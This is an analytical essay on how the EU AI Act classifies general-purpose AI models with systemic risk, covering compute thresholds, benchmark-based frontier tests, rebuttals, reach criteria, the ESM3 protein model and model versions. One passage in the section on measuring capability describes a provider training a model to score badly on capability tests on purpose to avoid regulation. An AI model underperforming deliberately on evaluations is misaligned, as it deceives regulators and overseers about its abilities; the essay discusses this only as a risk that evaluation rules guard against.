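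A threshold based on training costs would be easier for the public to understand than one based on compute, and Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that 10^25 FLOP corresponds to roughly $7 million. But the price of compute falls every year, so the same sum buys a larger model, and there is no agreed way to decide whether to count salaries and failed experiments. A compute threshold also keeps the burden on the few companies that can afford very large training runs.

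### Objections and replies

Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that the link between compute and capability is becoming less predictable, because small models often outperform larger ones. Results on a school mathematics test, described by Erben and colleagues, are good evidence for this. Models once needed about 34 billion parameters to answer 80% of the questions correctly. Researchers later raised the score of a 1.3-billion-parameter model from 45% to 68% by fine-tuning it on high-quality synthetic data, which took about 2% as much compute as its original training. Small models improved in this way still seem to lack the broad reasoning ability of large ones.

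Erben and colleagues reply that a threshold should identify the most advanced models of the day and need not track a fixed level of capability. If developers use efficiency gains to train still larger models, the most capable models will continue to use the most compute. They add that the Commission can designate a smaller model that turns out to be dangerous. This reply is consistent with the Act's comparative test, but it depends on the Commission noticing such a model and acting.

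Hooker also objected that nobody has given a clear scientific justification for the 10^25 threshold or for the 10^26 threshold in a former American rule. Erben and colleagues largely agree that regulators should explain their choice. They recommend 10^26, which would put all four test cases far below the threshold. The exact number is therefore a policy choice about how many models to supervise.

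Reasoning models, of which OpenAI's o1 was an early example, raise a different problem. They reason at length before answering, so part of their ability comes from compute spent on each answer (inference compute) rather than on training. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that the EU threshold counts only training compute and that no existing regime attaches duties to inference compute. A provider could therefore make a model much more useful by letting it run longer, without increasing its training total.

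Erben and colleagues answer that downstream companies usually apply these techniques, so a threshold for model developers need not cover them, and that the techniques do count when a developer uses them during training. The second point is stronger. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used an estimated 20% of the compute for its reasoning model R1 on training after pre-training, and the EU's count would include that. But developers of reasoning models often sell the long answers as part of their own service, so it is hard to treat inference as the responsibility of downstream companies. Erben and colleagues also acknowledge that the link between pre-training compute and capabilities has weakened. The objection hardly affects the four test cases, because all of them came out before o1.

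A more basic complaint is that compute is a poor measure of harm. Erben and colleagues call the relationship between capabilities and systemic risk "poorly understood". In one of their examples, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, fine-tuned a version of Llama 3.1 405B on pairs of better and worse answers, using about 5 × 10^20 operations, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the model's total. The average score in their tests rose only from 58.2 to 61.2, but Erben and colleagues warn that such low-compute techniques can greatly improve specific abilities that matter for systemic risk.

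The usual defence of the compute threshold, made by Heim and Koessler, is that compute is only a first filter. This fits the Act less well, because the extra duties apply before any regulator has examined the model. It is still reasonable if the provider's own evaluation and risk assessment, which make up much of those duties, count as the closer testing that should follow the filter.

The European think tank CERRE warns that compute thresholds could lock in particular technologies and business models. The warning appears in *Technological neutrality at the heart of effective AI regulation*, CERRE's summary of a paper it published by Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025). The paper, *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, examines whether the Act favours some technologies over others. Amazon and Microsoft, which have a commercial interest in AI rules, were among the CERRE members that supported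 the project, although CERRE states that they bear no responsibility for the contents.

Model merging shows how this could happen. Erben and colleagues note that merging two models adds their compute together without a proportional gain in capabilities, so a rule that counts the compute of both, as the Commission's does, may discourage a useful technique. A provider whose merged model crossed the threshold this way would have to rebut the presumption to avoid classification.

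## High-impact capabilities and the moving frontier

The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training compute exceeds a threshold. Under Article 3(64), a model has such capabilities if it at least equals "the most advanced" models, but the article gives no date for the comparison. GPT-4 was at the top in March 2023 but is far behind the best models of late 2026, so its status may depend on which year's models it has to match.

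### A fixed or a moving frontier

Under a fixed reading, a regulator compares a model with the best models available at its release, and the result is permanent. A moving reading uses the best models available now, so a model that once qualified can stop qualifying as its rivals improve.

The word "recorded" slightly supports the fixed reading, because it suggests a measurement already made. But researchers keep recording new capabilities, so the word fits both readings. The extra duties for systemic-risk models support the fixed reading more strongly. The European Commission expects providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks throughout a model's "entire lifecycle", which begins with the main pre-training run and continues while the model is in use. That would be an odd demand if a model left the category as soon as better ones came out.

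In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh point out that a model could lose its classification when other companies' releases move the frontier, even if its own risks and uses had not changed. They call this the "moving target problem". They add that if progress stalled, it would become unclear which models count as the most advanced.

Still, most of the official text supports a moving frontier. Under Recital 111, the compute threshold should change as algorithms and hardware improve, and Article 51(3) lets the European Commission adjust it to reflect the state of the art. In its guidelines, the Commission rejects a fixed level for high-impact capabilities and expects the level to change.

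These passages show that the standard rises for new models, but they don't settle whether an old model then stops counting as a systemic-risk model. The guidelines come closest to answering this in their section on rebuttals, where the Commission says it will assess whether a model is among the most advanced "at the time of notification". The Commission therefore compares a model with the frontier as it stands on that date.

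The two readings give similar results for new models, because a provider usually has to notify the Commission before or during training, when the best models are similar to those at release. The difference is large for the four test cases because they all came out before the notification duty began to apply in August 2025, so any notification would lead to a comparison with models from 2025 or later.

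"The most advanced models" must mean a group of models, not just the best one. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks, has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks. If only the leader had high-impact capabilities, most providers would leave the category within two months of entering it. The Act does not specify how far behind the leader a model can be and still qualify.

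### How the four models score

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts models that took different tests on one scale. Epoch AI's *Methodology* traces the approach to item response theory, which education researchers developed to compare students who sat different exams. For each benchmark, the expected score follows an S-shaped curve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, which Epoch AI reports as its ECI score. D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is the slope, which determines how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI estimates the values for all models and benchmarks together, so it can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, provided that results from other models link the benchmarks they were tested on.

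Epoch AI set the index's scale arbitrarily, placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Equal differences in score are meant to represent equal gains in capability. When the index launched, a five-point gain roughly corresponded to a doubling in the length of tasks a model could complete, as measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

The scores below come from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which covers models up to December 2025. The last column compares them with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which held the record of 167 in September 2026. These differences are approximate because Epoch AI recalculates older scores as new results come in.

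| Model | ECI score | Uncertainty interval | Points behind GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 125.8 | 114.6 to 132.7 | 41 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 126.6 | 118.3 to 131.0 | 40 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 132.3 | 125.2 to 134.0 | 35 |
| Mistral Large | 120.9 | 107.9 to 124.4 | 46 |

On the fixed reading, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus both had high-impact capabilities. GPT-4 scored seven points more than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, and led the index for about a year. Claude 3 Opus then took the lead by less than a point, far less than the uncertainty in either score. Claude 3 Opus still qualifies under Article 3(64), because a model only has to match the most advanced models.

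The score for Gemini 1.5 Pro is harder to interpret because 132.3 seems to belong to a later version, which Epoch AI lists at 132. Epoch AI's *Gemini 1.5 Pro* page shows 126 for what appears to be the original version. That score was level with GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, although the original does not appear among the record-setters. By the time Google released the later version in September 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview had reached 135.2. Gemini 1.5 Pro therefore probably never led, but at its release it matched the models that did.

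Mistral Large is the doubtful case. It came out almost a year after GPT-4 and scored five points lower, and even the top of its uncertainty interval is below GPT-4's central estimate. However, among the earlier models in Epoch AI's table, only two versions of GPT-4 scored higher, although the table omits Gemini Ultra. Mistral Large was behind the frontier if GPT-4 alone defined it, but it may have been part of the frontier if that included the best models of several companies.

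None of the four models has high-impact capabilities today on the moving reading. When the duties began to apply in August 2025, OpenAI's o3-pro scored 148.8, at least 16 points more than each of the four. Even GPT-4o mini, a small, cheap model that OpenAI released in July 2024, scores 127.0, slightly more than GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. According to Epoch AI, the record score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, has since reported on a successor to GPT-6 Astra, so the gap may be larger than the table shows.

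The compute presumption stays at 10^25 FLOP until the Commission changes it, even as the frontier moves, so it can still cover a model whose capabilities fell behind years ago. If GPT-4's training compute was above the threshold, it is in the category today because of the presumption, even though few people would call it one of the most advanced models.

The index can underrate a model that excels in one field, and Epoch AI warns that developers can optimise for certain benchmarks, which makes their models look better than they are. These weaknesses matter for a five-point gap such as the one between Mistral Large and GPT-4, but they are very unlikely to explain a gap of 35 points or more.

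### Is high capability enough?

Hacker and colleagues argue that even a model at the frontier does not belong in the category on the strength of its capabilities alone. Their argument runs as follows, with the third step implicit in their appeal to the purpose of the rules:

1. Read in isolation, Article 51(1)(a) makes high-impact capabilities sufficient for classification.
2. The Act defines those capabilities only by comparison with other models. Any model among the most advanced would therefore qualify, even one that posed no systemic risk because its guardrails were nearly perfect.
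3. The extra duties exist to deal with systemic risk, so it would be pointless to apply them to such a model.
4. Article 3(65) defines systemic risk separately and requires more than capability. The risk must be significant and able to spread at scale across the value chain, as well as specific to high-impact capabilities.
5. High-impact capabilities are therefore necessary but not sufficient, and the model must also exhibit systemic risk.

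The fourth step is weaker than it looks because Article 3(65) has a function even if capability is sufficient for classification. It defines the risks that providers must assess under Article 55 and can deny in a rebuttal. The conclusion also contradicts Recital 111, under which systemic risks result from particularly high capabilities, so a model with high-impact capabilities "should be considered to present systemic risks". A recital cannot override an article, but this one matches the plain wording of Article 51(1).

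The European Commission partly accepts this argument, writing in its guidelines that models with high-impact capabilities "typically" present systemic risks and that there may be exceptions. Both sides therefore agree that high capability does not guarantee systemic risk, and they mainly dispute who bears the burden of proof. Hacker and colleagues would exclude a model from the category unless it exhibits systemic risk, while the Commission includes a model above the compute threshold unless the Commission accepts the provider's rebuttal. This difference determines how a model is classified when evidence about its risks is thin, as it usually is before release.

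The Commission also rejects the example of the nearly perfect guardrails, because it does not accept safety measures, even planned ones, as grounds for exclusion. This is the better view, because guardrails can fail, and a provider whose guardrails took its model out of the category would no longer have a duty under Article 55 to maintain them. The provider can still count its safety measures toward the mitigation that Article 55 requires.

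Even if a model did have to exhibit systemic risk, the moving frontier would matter, because the risk must be "specific" to high-impact capabilities. Hacker and colleagues consider three meanings of this word:

- The type of risk must be unique to the most advanced models. This would exclude most risks, since older models can also help with cyberattacks or disinformation.
- The level of risk must be significantly higher in the most advanced models than in others.
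- The risk must come from capabilities that the most advanced models have, even if other models share them. This would include risks from ordinary text generation, such as false statements and discrimination.

Hacker and colleagues would prefer a broad definition like the last one but conclude that the Act supports the test based on the level of risk. Suppose many models can give some help to someone trying to build a biological weapon. Under this test, the risk is systemic only if the most advanced models help considerably more. GPT-4 may have met that condition in 2023, when the alternatives were much weaker. Today it would be hard to show that GPT-4 adds much to a risk that newer and more capable models already pose.

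Hacker and colleagues regard this as a defect in the law, because a serious risk is still serious when it is common. They mention image generators far behind the frontier that people have used to make sexualised images of others without consent. They want the Act to define systemic risk independently of how advanced a model is, and then state openly which risky models have extra duties. Lawmakers could then exempt small companies or weaker models for practical reasons, without implying that such models cannot cause systemic harm.

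### Measuring capability

The Commission plans to specify how to measure capabilities in delegated acts, which supplement the law. The Joint Research Centre has published proposals from outside experts, which do not represent the Commission's position. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) recommends combining results from six public benchmarks into one score and comparing it with a reference model's score.

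To demonstrate the method, they ran 33 models on four of the benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (exam questions on many subjects), GPQA-diamond (very hard science questions), the most difficult level of MATH (mathematics problems) and HumanEval (programming tasks). They then used principal component analysis, a technique that finds the weighted sum of the scores that best captures the differences between models. This sum accounted for 69% of the variation:

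score = 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA-diamond + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

The formula takes benchmark results as fractions. For Claude 3 Opus, it gives 1.80 + 1.45 + 0.87 + 1.61 − 5.25 = 0.48, which differs from the published 0.49 only because of rounding.

| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-diamond | MATH, level 5 | HumanEval | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, second version | 76.3% | 61.1% | 71.5% | 86.0% | 2.10 |
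| GPT-4o | 73.5% | 43.9% | 47.6% | 90.2% | 0.99 |
| Mistral Large 2, November 2024 | 69.7% | 41.9% | 55.6% | 86.6% | 0.94 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 69.4% | 44.4% | 37.7% | 81.1% | 0.49 |

Hobbhahn and colleagues chose GPT-4o as an illustrative reference model for February 2025. By that standard, Gemini 1.5 Pro had high-impact capabilities and Claude 3 Opus did not, although it had set the record on Epoch AI's index less than a year earlier. Mistral Large 2 would have qualified with a score 1.6 percentage points higher on GPQA-diamond. GPT-4 and the original Mistral Large are not among the 33 models.

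The result depends heavily on the reference model. If the reference had been OpenAI's o1-preview, which scored 2.79, Gemini 1.5 Pro would also have failed. Hobbhahn and colleagues considered o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 a more realistic choice by July 2025. Their method can rank models, but it cannot determine how good a model has to be to count as one of the most advanced. They leave that for the regulator to decide on legal, policy and risk grounds.

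They also propose updating the benchmarks and the cut-off every six months, and they accept that some models would then no longer have high-impact capabilities. This is a clear version of the moving reading, and it goes further than the Commission's guidelines, which describe a comparison at notification but no regular re-examination of older models. The regulator would also retire a benchmark once the three best models scored within one percentage point of the maximum, because their scores would no longer show which was better.

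To keep costs down, weak models would take only some of the tests. In Hobbhahn and colleagues' example, a model that scored below 65% on MMLU-Pro would need no further tests. Models that passed the early stages would eventually take the more expensive tests, which measure how well they carry out longer programming and machine-learning tasks.

The ranking changed little when Hobbhahn and colleagues removed a benchmark, but a technical fault distorted one result. DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, came third from last because it repeatedly ran out of tokens before it could answer. A provider that wanted to avoid classification could also produce a low score on purpose, for example by training the model to do badly on the tests. Hobbhahn and colleagues would prohibit training on the test questions and use the regulator's result if the regulator got better performance from the model with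 the same methods. They also expect providers' concern for their reputation to help, since a poor score makes a model look bad to customers.

### Measuring risk

A capability score gives little direct information about harm. Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, argues that a model can be below the frontier in general ability and still be dangerous, for example because it readily helps with cyberattacks. He proposes two triggers for classification: a model's general capabilities and its tendency to cause specific harms, as measured by safety benchmarks.

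All models would first take fairly cheap capability tests, along with checks for manipulation and for behaviour that could lead to a loss of human control. Models that exceeded a minimum level of capability would then take targeted safety tests, as would weaker models meant for sensitive uses, such as medical diagnosis or critical infrastructure. Article 51(1)(a) mentions only high-impact capabilities, so the Commission would probably have to designate these weaker models under point (b).

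Safety benchmarks are much less mature than capability benchmarks. Vanschoren considers the tests for cyberattacks quite advanced, but those for manipulation and loss of control are at an early stage. AI Luminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, covers 12 types of hazard and measures how well a model resists requests for dangerous or illegal content. Many models failed more than 10% of the time.

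However, a provider would find it hard to use such a result to argue against classification. A model may resist dangerous requests because its developer trained it to refuse them, and that training is a safety measure. In that case, a good score would help the provider meet its duties but would not exempt it from them. To prove that its model lacks dangerous capabilities, a provider would have to test it with its safeguards switched off or removed.

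Both kinds of benchmark also miss things that matter for systemic risk. A fixed set of questions can't anticipate every harmful way people and models might interact, and skilled attackers can find weaknesses the test designers did not think of. Vanschoren therefore also wants human experts to probe the models and monitoring to continue after release. According to Recital 111, too, people may understand a model's full range of capabilities better once it is on the market. Benchmarks also can't measure how many people a model affects, which is the subject of the Joint Research Centre's *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*.

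### What a rebuttal could argue

A provider can try to show that its model lacks high-impact capabilities, or that the model has them but presents no systemic risk. According to the European Commission, an argument about capabilities must be well substantiated and "manifestly" call into question the presumption that the model has them. The provider should include benchmark results, or forecasts if training is not finished. The Commission also strongly advises it to describe anything else that affects the model's capabilities, such as the number of parameters, the training data, the tools it can use and the length of text it can process. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral would therefore have to give the Commission information they have not made public.

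Training compute above the threshold triggers the presumption, and the Commission also considers how far above the threshold it is. A provider would therefore find it harder to rebut the presumption for a model trained with 10^26 FLOP than for one trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The estimates for the four test cases are all close to the threshold by this standard, which would help their providers.

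These models were released before the rules applied, so any rebuttal at release is hypothetical. OpenAI could not credibly have argued in March 2023 that GPT-4 lacked high-impact capabilities, because it outperformed every earlier model on the index. Anthropic would have had the same problem with Claude 3 Opus a year later. Both companies would have had to argue that their models presented no systemic risk despite their capabilities, without relying on refusals or filters. That would have been hard to prove for a new model whose abilities nobody had fully explored.

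Google's position on Gemini 1.5 Pro would have been only slightly better. The original version scored about the same as the leading models, so it "matched" them in the sense of Article 3(64), even though Google could have argued that it never led the field. The second version scored well above GPT-4, which would have weakened Google's case further.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all now argue, without relying on safety measures, that their models are 35 to 41 points behind the record and no longer among the most advanced. The Commission would find it hard to reject this argument without departing from its own guidelines, under which the time of notification is decisive and the standard can change. It could point to compute above the threshold, but that only supports a presumption, and years of benchmark results are better evidence of what these models can do.

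At release, Mistral would have had the best case of the four for rebutting the presumption. It could have argued that Mistral Large scored five points less than a model almost a year older, and that its training compute was at most slightly above the threshold. The Commission could have replied that very few models were better at the time. It could not say that today, because Mistral Large is 46 points behind GPT-6 Astra and well behind many smaller models. Mistral may not need a rebuttal, because the presumption does not apply if the company's own records put the training compute at or below 10^25 FLOP.

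## Grounds for designating a model below the compute threshold

Annex XIII lists seven criteria that the Commission must consider before it designates a model under Article 51(1)(b). The annex does not weight them or specify how many a model must meet. The Digital Omnibus left the list unchanged, according to Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act.

### Parameters, data and compute

The first three criteria are the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and the training compute. The Commission may also gauge compute from a combination of indirect signs, such as the estimated cost, duration or energy consumption of the training.

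These criteria overlap. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens (C ≈ 6 × P × D), so a model trained with 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP was trained on about 15.8 trillion tokens if it has 100 billion parameters, or 7.9 trillion if it has 200 billion. Because more parameters mean fewer tokens for a given amount of compute, the two counts add little information once the compute is known. Data quality is more independent, because well-chosen text can make a model better than others trained with the same compute.

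An outsider can check the parameter count only if the provider publishes it. Mistral did so for Mistral Large 4 in October 2026, giving 1 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active. Annex XI requires providers to document parameters, data and compute and to give this documentation to the AI Office on request, but not to publish it. Under Annex XII, providers must give companies that build on a model the parameter count and some information about the data, but not the compute. Everyone else has the public summary of training content, which reveals little about data quality, and outside estimates of compute.

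### Modalities, benchmarks and autonomy

The fourth criterion covers what a model takes in and produces, such as text, images or biological sequences. It also includes state-of-the-art thresholds for each modality, which suggests the Commission should compare an image model with the best image models. Anyone can identify a model's modalities by reading its documentation or trying it. The thresholds are harder to check because the Commission is still planning its rules for measuring capabilities.

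The fifth criterion is the model's results on benchmarks and other evaluations. The Commission should consider how many tasks the model can do without extra training, how well it learns new ones, how autonomous and scalable it is, and which tools it has access to. Outsiders can test much of this if the provider sells access to the model, though usually only with the safeguards switched on.

Autonomy and tool use matter most for AI agents, which take in information from their environment and act on it, for example by running commands in other software. The European Commission writes in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that these two factors "can be decisive" when it designates a model behind an agent, but it calls its views on agents preliminary because the technology is changing fast.

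A model that can run commands and correct its mistakes could carry out many steps of a cyberattack that a text-only model would leave to a person. Part of this ability comes from scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it plan and use tools. Scaffolding adds nothing to the training compute, which is a good reason to consider more than compute when designating a model. According to an unofficial copy of a European Commission question-and-answer page, models below the threshold may pose systemic risks through their reach, scalability or scaffolding.

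The tools a model can use are often part of the product built around it. The same model may have a web browser and a command line in one company's agent and neither in another's. Annex XIII refers to the tools a model "has access to" but doesn't specify whether tools added by customers count. If they do, the Commission could designate a model because of something its provider did not build. It would be fairer to test how well the model works with a standard set of tools, since that measures the model itself.

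### Market reach and end users

The last two criteria concern the people and companies that use a model. Under point (f), the Commission considers whether the model has a high impact on the EU's internal market because of its reach. The Act presumes such an impact if the provider has made the model available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU. Point (g) is the number of registered end users, for which the Act sets no threshold.

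The presumption settles only one of the seven criteria, so a model with 10,001 business users does not automatically become a systemic-risk model. The Commission still has to decide whether to designate it.

It is also unclear which customers to count. "Made available" could cover every business customer who can select the model, even if most never do. On that reading, a little-used model would pass 10,000 as soon as a large cloud platform offered it. Counting only customers who use the model would measure its impact better, but the wording does not require it.

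The outside experts who studied reach for the Joint Research Centre prefer to measure it by use. They count the people who interact directly with a model and exclude those who only read an article it wrote, because otherwise almost every internet user would count. Their main concern is bias. A slight political slant or a repeated stereotype may hardly matter in one conversation, but it could influence public opinion if millions of people use the same model, even one that is not at the frontier. The experts think that reach alone could not plausibly cause a catastrophe, but that its harms are almost certainly happening already.

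One proposal is to treat reach as relevant only when a model has millions of users. That is far more than the Act's threshold of 10,000 business users, but the two figures measure different things, since a single business user may be a company that offers the model to a million customers. In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker and colleagues call this spread from a model into the products built on it "vertical", as opposed to the "horizontal" spread of content among a platform's users.

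Outsiders cannot check either number. The Joint Research Centre's experts reject downloads, search volume and news coverage as substitutes because they do not show how many people in the EU use a particular model. Surveys would not work either, because most people know that they use ChatGPT but not which model or version. The experts propose that every large company offering access to a model report its monthly users, counted separately for apps and APIs. An API count on its own would be too low, because one API customer may run an app with many users. The experts leave open whether the AI Act allows the Commission to demand such reports.

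### ChatGPT's users and a model's users

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms and search engines, does require public user numbers. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, search engines must publish their average number of monthly EU users at least every six months, and the Commission can designate those with 45 million or more as "very large".

ChatGPT is far above that level. Euronews (2025) reported that its search feature had an average of 120.4 million monthly EU users in the six months to September 2025. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page gives 185.6 million for the six months to September 2026. Both figures exclude people who use ChatGPT only for other purposes, so ChatGPT as a whole must have at least as many users.

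The Commission designated ChatGPT under the DSA on 31 August 2026, as reported in Reuters' *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox to adhere to EU's "very large platform" rules*. According to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026), the Commission relied on the company's own figures. This designation applies to a service and does not classify any OpenAI model under the AI Act.

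A model that served only 5% of ChatGPT search's 185.6 million EU users would still have about 9.3 million users, well within the range that the Joint Research Centre's experts consider relevant. But the total does not show how OpenAI divides these users among its models, so ChatGPT's popularity in 2026 is no evidence that GPT-4, released in 2023, still has many users.

### Mistral Large just below the threshold

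Epoch AI estimates that Mistral Large's training compute was only just above 10^25 FLOP. If the true figure was 9.5 × 10^24, the presumption would not apply, and the Commission would need other grounds to designate the model.

| Criterion | What is known about Mistral Large | Support for designation |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters and data | Too little to calculate the compute | Unclear |
| Compute | 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, by assumption | Weak |
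| Modalities | Text | None beyond an ordinary language model |
| Benchmarks and autonomy | 5 points behind GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index, 46 behind the record of September 2026 | Arguable at release, very weak today |
| Business users | No count for the model | Strong if at least 10,000 are in the EU |
| End users | No count for the model | Unclear |

Mistral Large's training compute is only 5% below the threshold, so it is similar in scale to some models that the Act covers automatically. But if the Commission treated every model just below the threshold as if it had reached it, it would in effect lower the threshold. Mistral Large's capabilities might have supported a designation in early 2024, when few models were better, but the rules did not yet apply. Reach is therefore the only criterion that could still make a substantial difference.

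The public evidence about Mistral's reach covers the whole company, and its users may be using models much newer than Mistral Large. Mistral states on its help pages that it has fewer than 45 million average monthly users in the EU, but it doesn't give the exact number.

In February 2026, PYMNTS's *Mistral Pushes EU AI Freedom as Revenues Top $400 Million* relayed a Financial Times report that Mistral had more than 100 large enterprise customers and that its latest monthly sales, multiplied by twelve, exceeded $400 million. That customer count is far below 10,000 business users, but it leaves out small companies and may include customers outside the EU. The revenue does not show whether Mistral reaches 10,000 either. If 100 large customers paid $3 million a year each, the remaining $100 million could come from 10,000 small businesses paying $10,000 each, or from a few dozen medium-sized ones.

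To apply the presumption, the Commission would need to know how many registered EU businesses have access to Mistral Large itself, including through other companies' cloud services. It would also need to decide whether to count businesses that have access but never use the model.

Mistral could dispute a designation based on reach alone, even with 10,000 business users. Hacker and colleagues read Article 3(65) as treating a risk as systemic only if it is significantly higher in the most advanced models. Harms from wide use, such as bias, do not meet this test because a mediocre model can cause them too.

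The Commission could answer that Article 51(1)(b) lets it rely on equivalent "capabilities or an impact", and that Recital 111 mentions significant market impact due to reach as an alternative to high-impact capabilities. Points (f) and (g) would also have little purpose if only capabilities mattered. This reply is strong enough for reach to be decisive when a model is close to the frontier. It is less convincing for a model as far behind as Mistral Large is now, so a new designation would be hard to justify unless the model turned out to have very many users.

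### The case of ESM3

ESM3 is a family of protein models from the company EvolutionaryScale. It works with a protein's amino acid sequence, three-dimensional structure and function. The model predicts the missing parts from whatever a user supplies, so researchers can use it to design new proteins.

Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, conclude that the Act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3 at present, but that it should. Designation is one of the remedies they propose. Their argument has these steps:

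1. A biological attack involves seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent. ESM3 could make four of them easier: designing the agent, learning from tests, building it and turning it into a weapon.
2. Making several steps easier raises the chance that an attacker completes them all.
3. Anyone can download the smallest version, which has 1.4 billion parameters, so the provider cannot control who uses it.
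4. The extra duties would require the provider to assess and reduce this risk.
5. The Act's authors had such dangers in mind. Annex XIII names biological sequences, and Recital 110 mentions lower barriers to developing weapons.
6. The Commission could therefore interpret "general-purpose AI model" broadly and designate ESM3 despite its low training compute.

The most serious objection to the last step is that the Commission can designate only general-purpose AI models, and ESM3 may not be one. Its tasks are varied, but they all concern proteins, and it neither receives nor produces human language. The Commission's guidelines treat the ability to generate language, images or video as a sign of a general-purpose model, and they give models of weather or physical systems as examples outside the definition.

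Qureshi and colleagues reply that the Act never defines "significant generality" and that the guidelines are not binding. They also cite Recital 98, which says that a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data with self-supervision, should count as general. This is their best textual argument, but a recital cannot override Article 3(63), which requires the model to perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". Annex XIII's reference to biological sequences helps them less. Language models can also read and write such sequences, so the reference can have a purpose even if the Annex does not cover specialised protein models.

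The compute figure is also doubtful. Qureshi and colleagues give 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP for the smallest version, along with 771 billion training tokens. At the usual estimate of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, training a model with 1.4 billion parameters on that data once would take only about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP. The developers would have had to go through the data about 165 times to reach the reported figure, compared with two or three times for the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters. The figure therefore probably belongs to the largest version, which people can use only through an API with safety filters. The smallest version, which is freely available, would then be well below even the 10^23 FLOP that the guidelines use to identify general-purpose models.

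The evidence of danger is limited too. Qureshi and colleagues judged each step from ESM3's documentation and did not test whether the model helps anyone. They acknowledge that their method simplifies practical obstacles such as obtaining materials and laboratory access, and they cite researchers who think current biological tools are unlikely to add much real-world risk. Designating ESM3 also could not recall copies of the open version that people have already downloaded.

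ESM3 may well deserve oversight, but designation is a poor way to provide it while the model's general-purpose status is so doubtful. Qureshi and colleagues would prefer to combine designation with new guidelines. They also discuss amending Article 51 to let the Commission designate dangerous models that are not general-purpose. This would be a more secure solution, but it would take much longer.

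### Discretion and predictability

The broad criteria let the Commission respond to dangers that a compute threshold misses. For example, it could designate a small model that runs capable agents, or one that gained most of its ability through distillation from a larger model. A fixed list of scores would probably have missed some of these cases, since lawmakers cannot predict how developers will make models more powerful.

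A provider below the threshold cannot easily predict whether the Commission will designate its model. The annex gives only one number, 10,000 business users, and it applies to just one criterion. Providers of open models may not know how widely their models are used, because other companies host them and individuals run them on their own computers. The Commission does not expect providers below the threshold to carry out the extra duties before designation, so they do not risk a fine for guessing wrong. They still have to plan for duties that could apply after a model becomes popular.

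Those duties may also be poorly suited to the reason for designation. Hacker and colleagues point out that the Code of Practice singles out four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Ordinary bias, the main concern about widely used models, is not among them, though providers must consider fundamental rights when they look for other risks. The Joint Research Centre's experts, who worked from an earlier draft of the Code, thought most of its duties were general enough to cover bias.

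Hacker and colleagues want explicit thresholds, which could be based on benchmark results, release dates or the size of the provider. The Joint Research Centre's experts suggest collecting user numbers for several months before choosing a threshold for reach, because nobody yet knows how many people use each model. A published threshold would help providers plan, but it would work best as a signal that the Commission will examine a model more closely. If it were the only test, a provider could avoid designation by splitting its users among several similar models.

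## When several versions count as one model

Splitting users among several models helps a provider avoid designation only if the law treats those models as separate. The AI Act classifies individual models, but informal lists often name a family, such as "Claude 3.5/4", or only a company. A family is a group of releases that share a brand name, and a version is a single release. Under the Act, a family can contain several models, and versions with different names can count as one model.

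### One pre-training run, one model

The Act does not specify when a changed model becomes a new one. The European Commission's guidelines use the large pre-training run as the starting point. Any later changes made by the provider or on its behalf, such as fine-tuning, produce another version of the same model, whether they happen before or after release.

The European Commission says in its answers to frequently asked questions that developers often make small changes to a model after release. Sometimes they train it further and sell the result under a new name, and people call it a "new model". The Commission thinks it is currently hard to draw a good line between changes that matter and changes that don't, so for now it counts every version from the same run as one model to give providers legal certainty.

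A provider can easily apply this rule because it knows which training run produced each version. Outsiders often can't, and the Commission concedes that they may need unpublished technical details to tell whether a release is a new model.

Another objection is that the Commission treats only other companies' modifications as able to create new models, whereas Recital 97 says that models may be "modified or fine-tuned into new models" without that limit. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the guidelines, concludes that later work by the original provider never creates a new model, however much compute it uses. This is a generous reading of the Act, but it usually leaves no gap in supervision, because the original provider's duties cover the model's whole lifecycle.

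Because the versions count as one model, their compute adds up. A model with 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP after its first release would pass the threshold if the provider used another 6 × 10^23 FLOP to improve it, and the classification should then cover the older version too. The same logic suggests that the Commission should add up the users of all versions when it considers a model's reach, so a provider could not lower the count by splitting users among versions from a single run.

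An accepted rebuttal would also carry over to later versions, but the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, as they might if a new version were much more capable.

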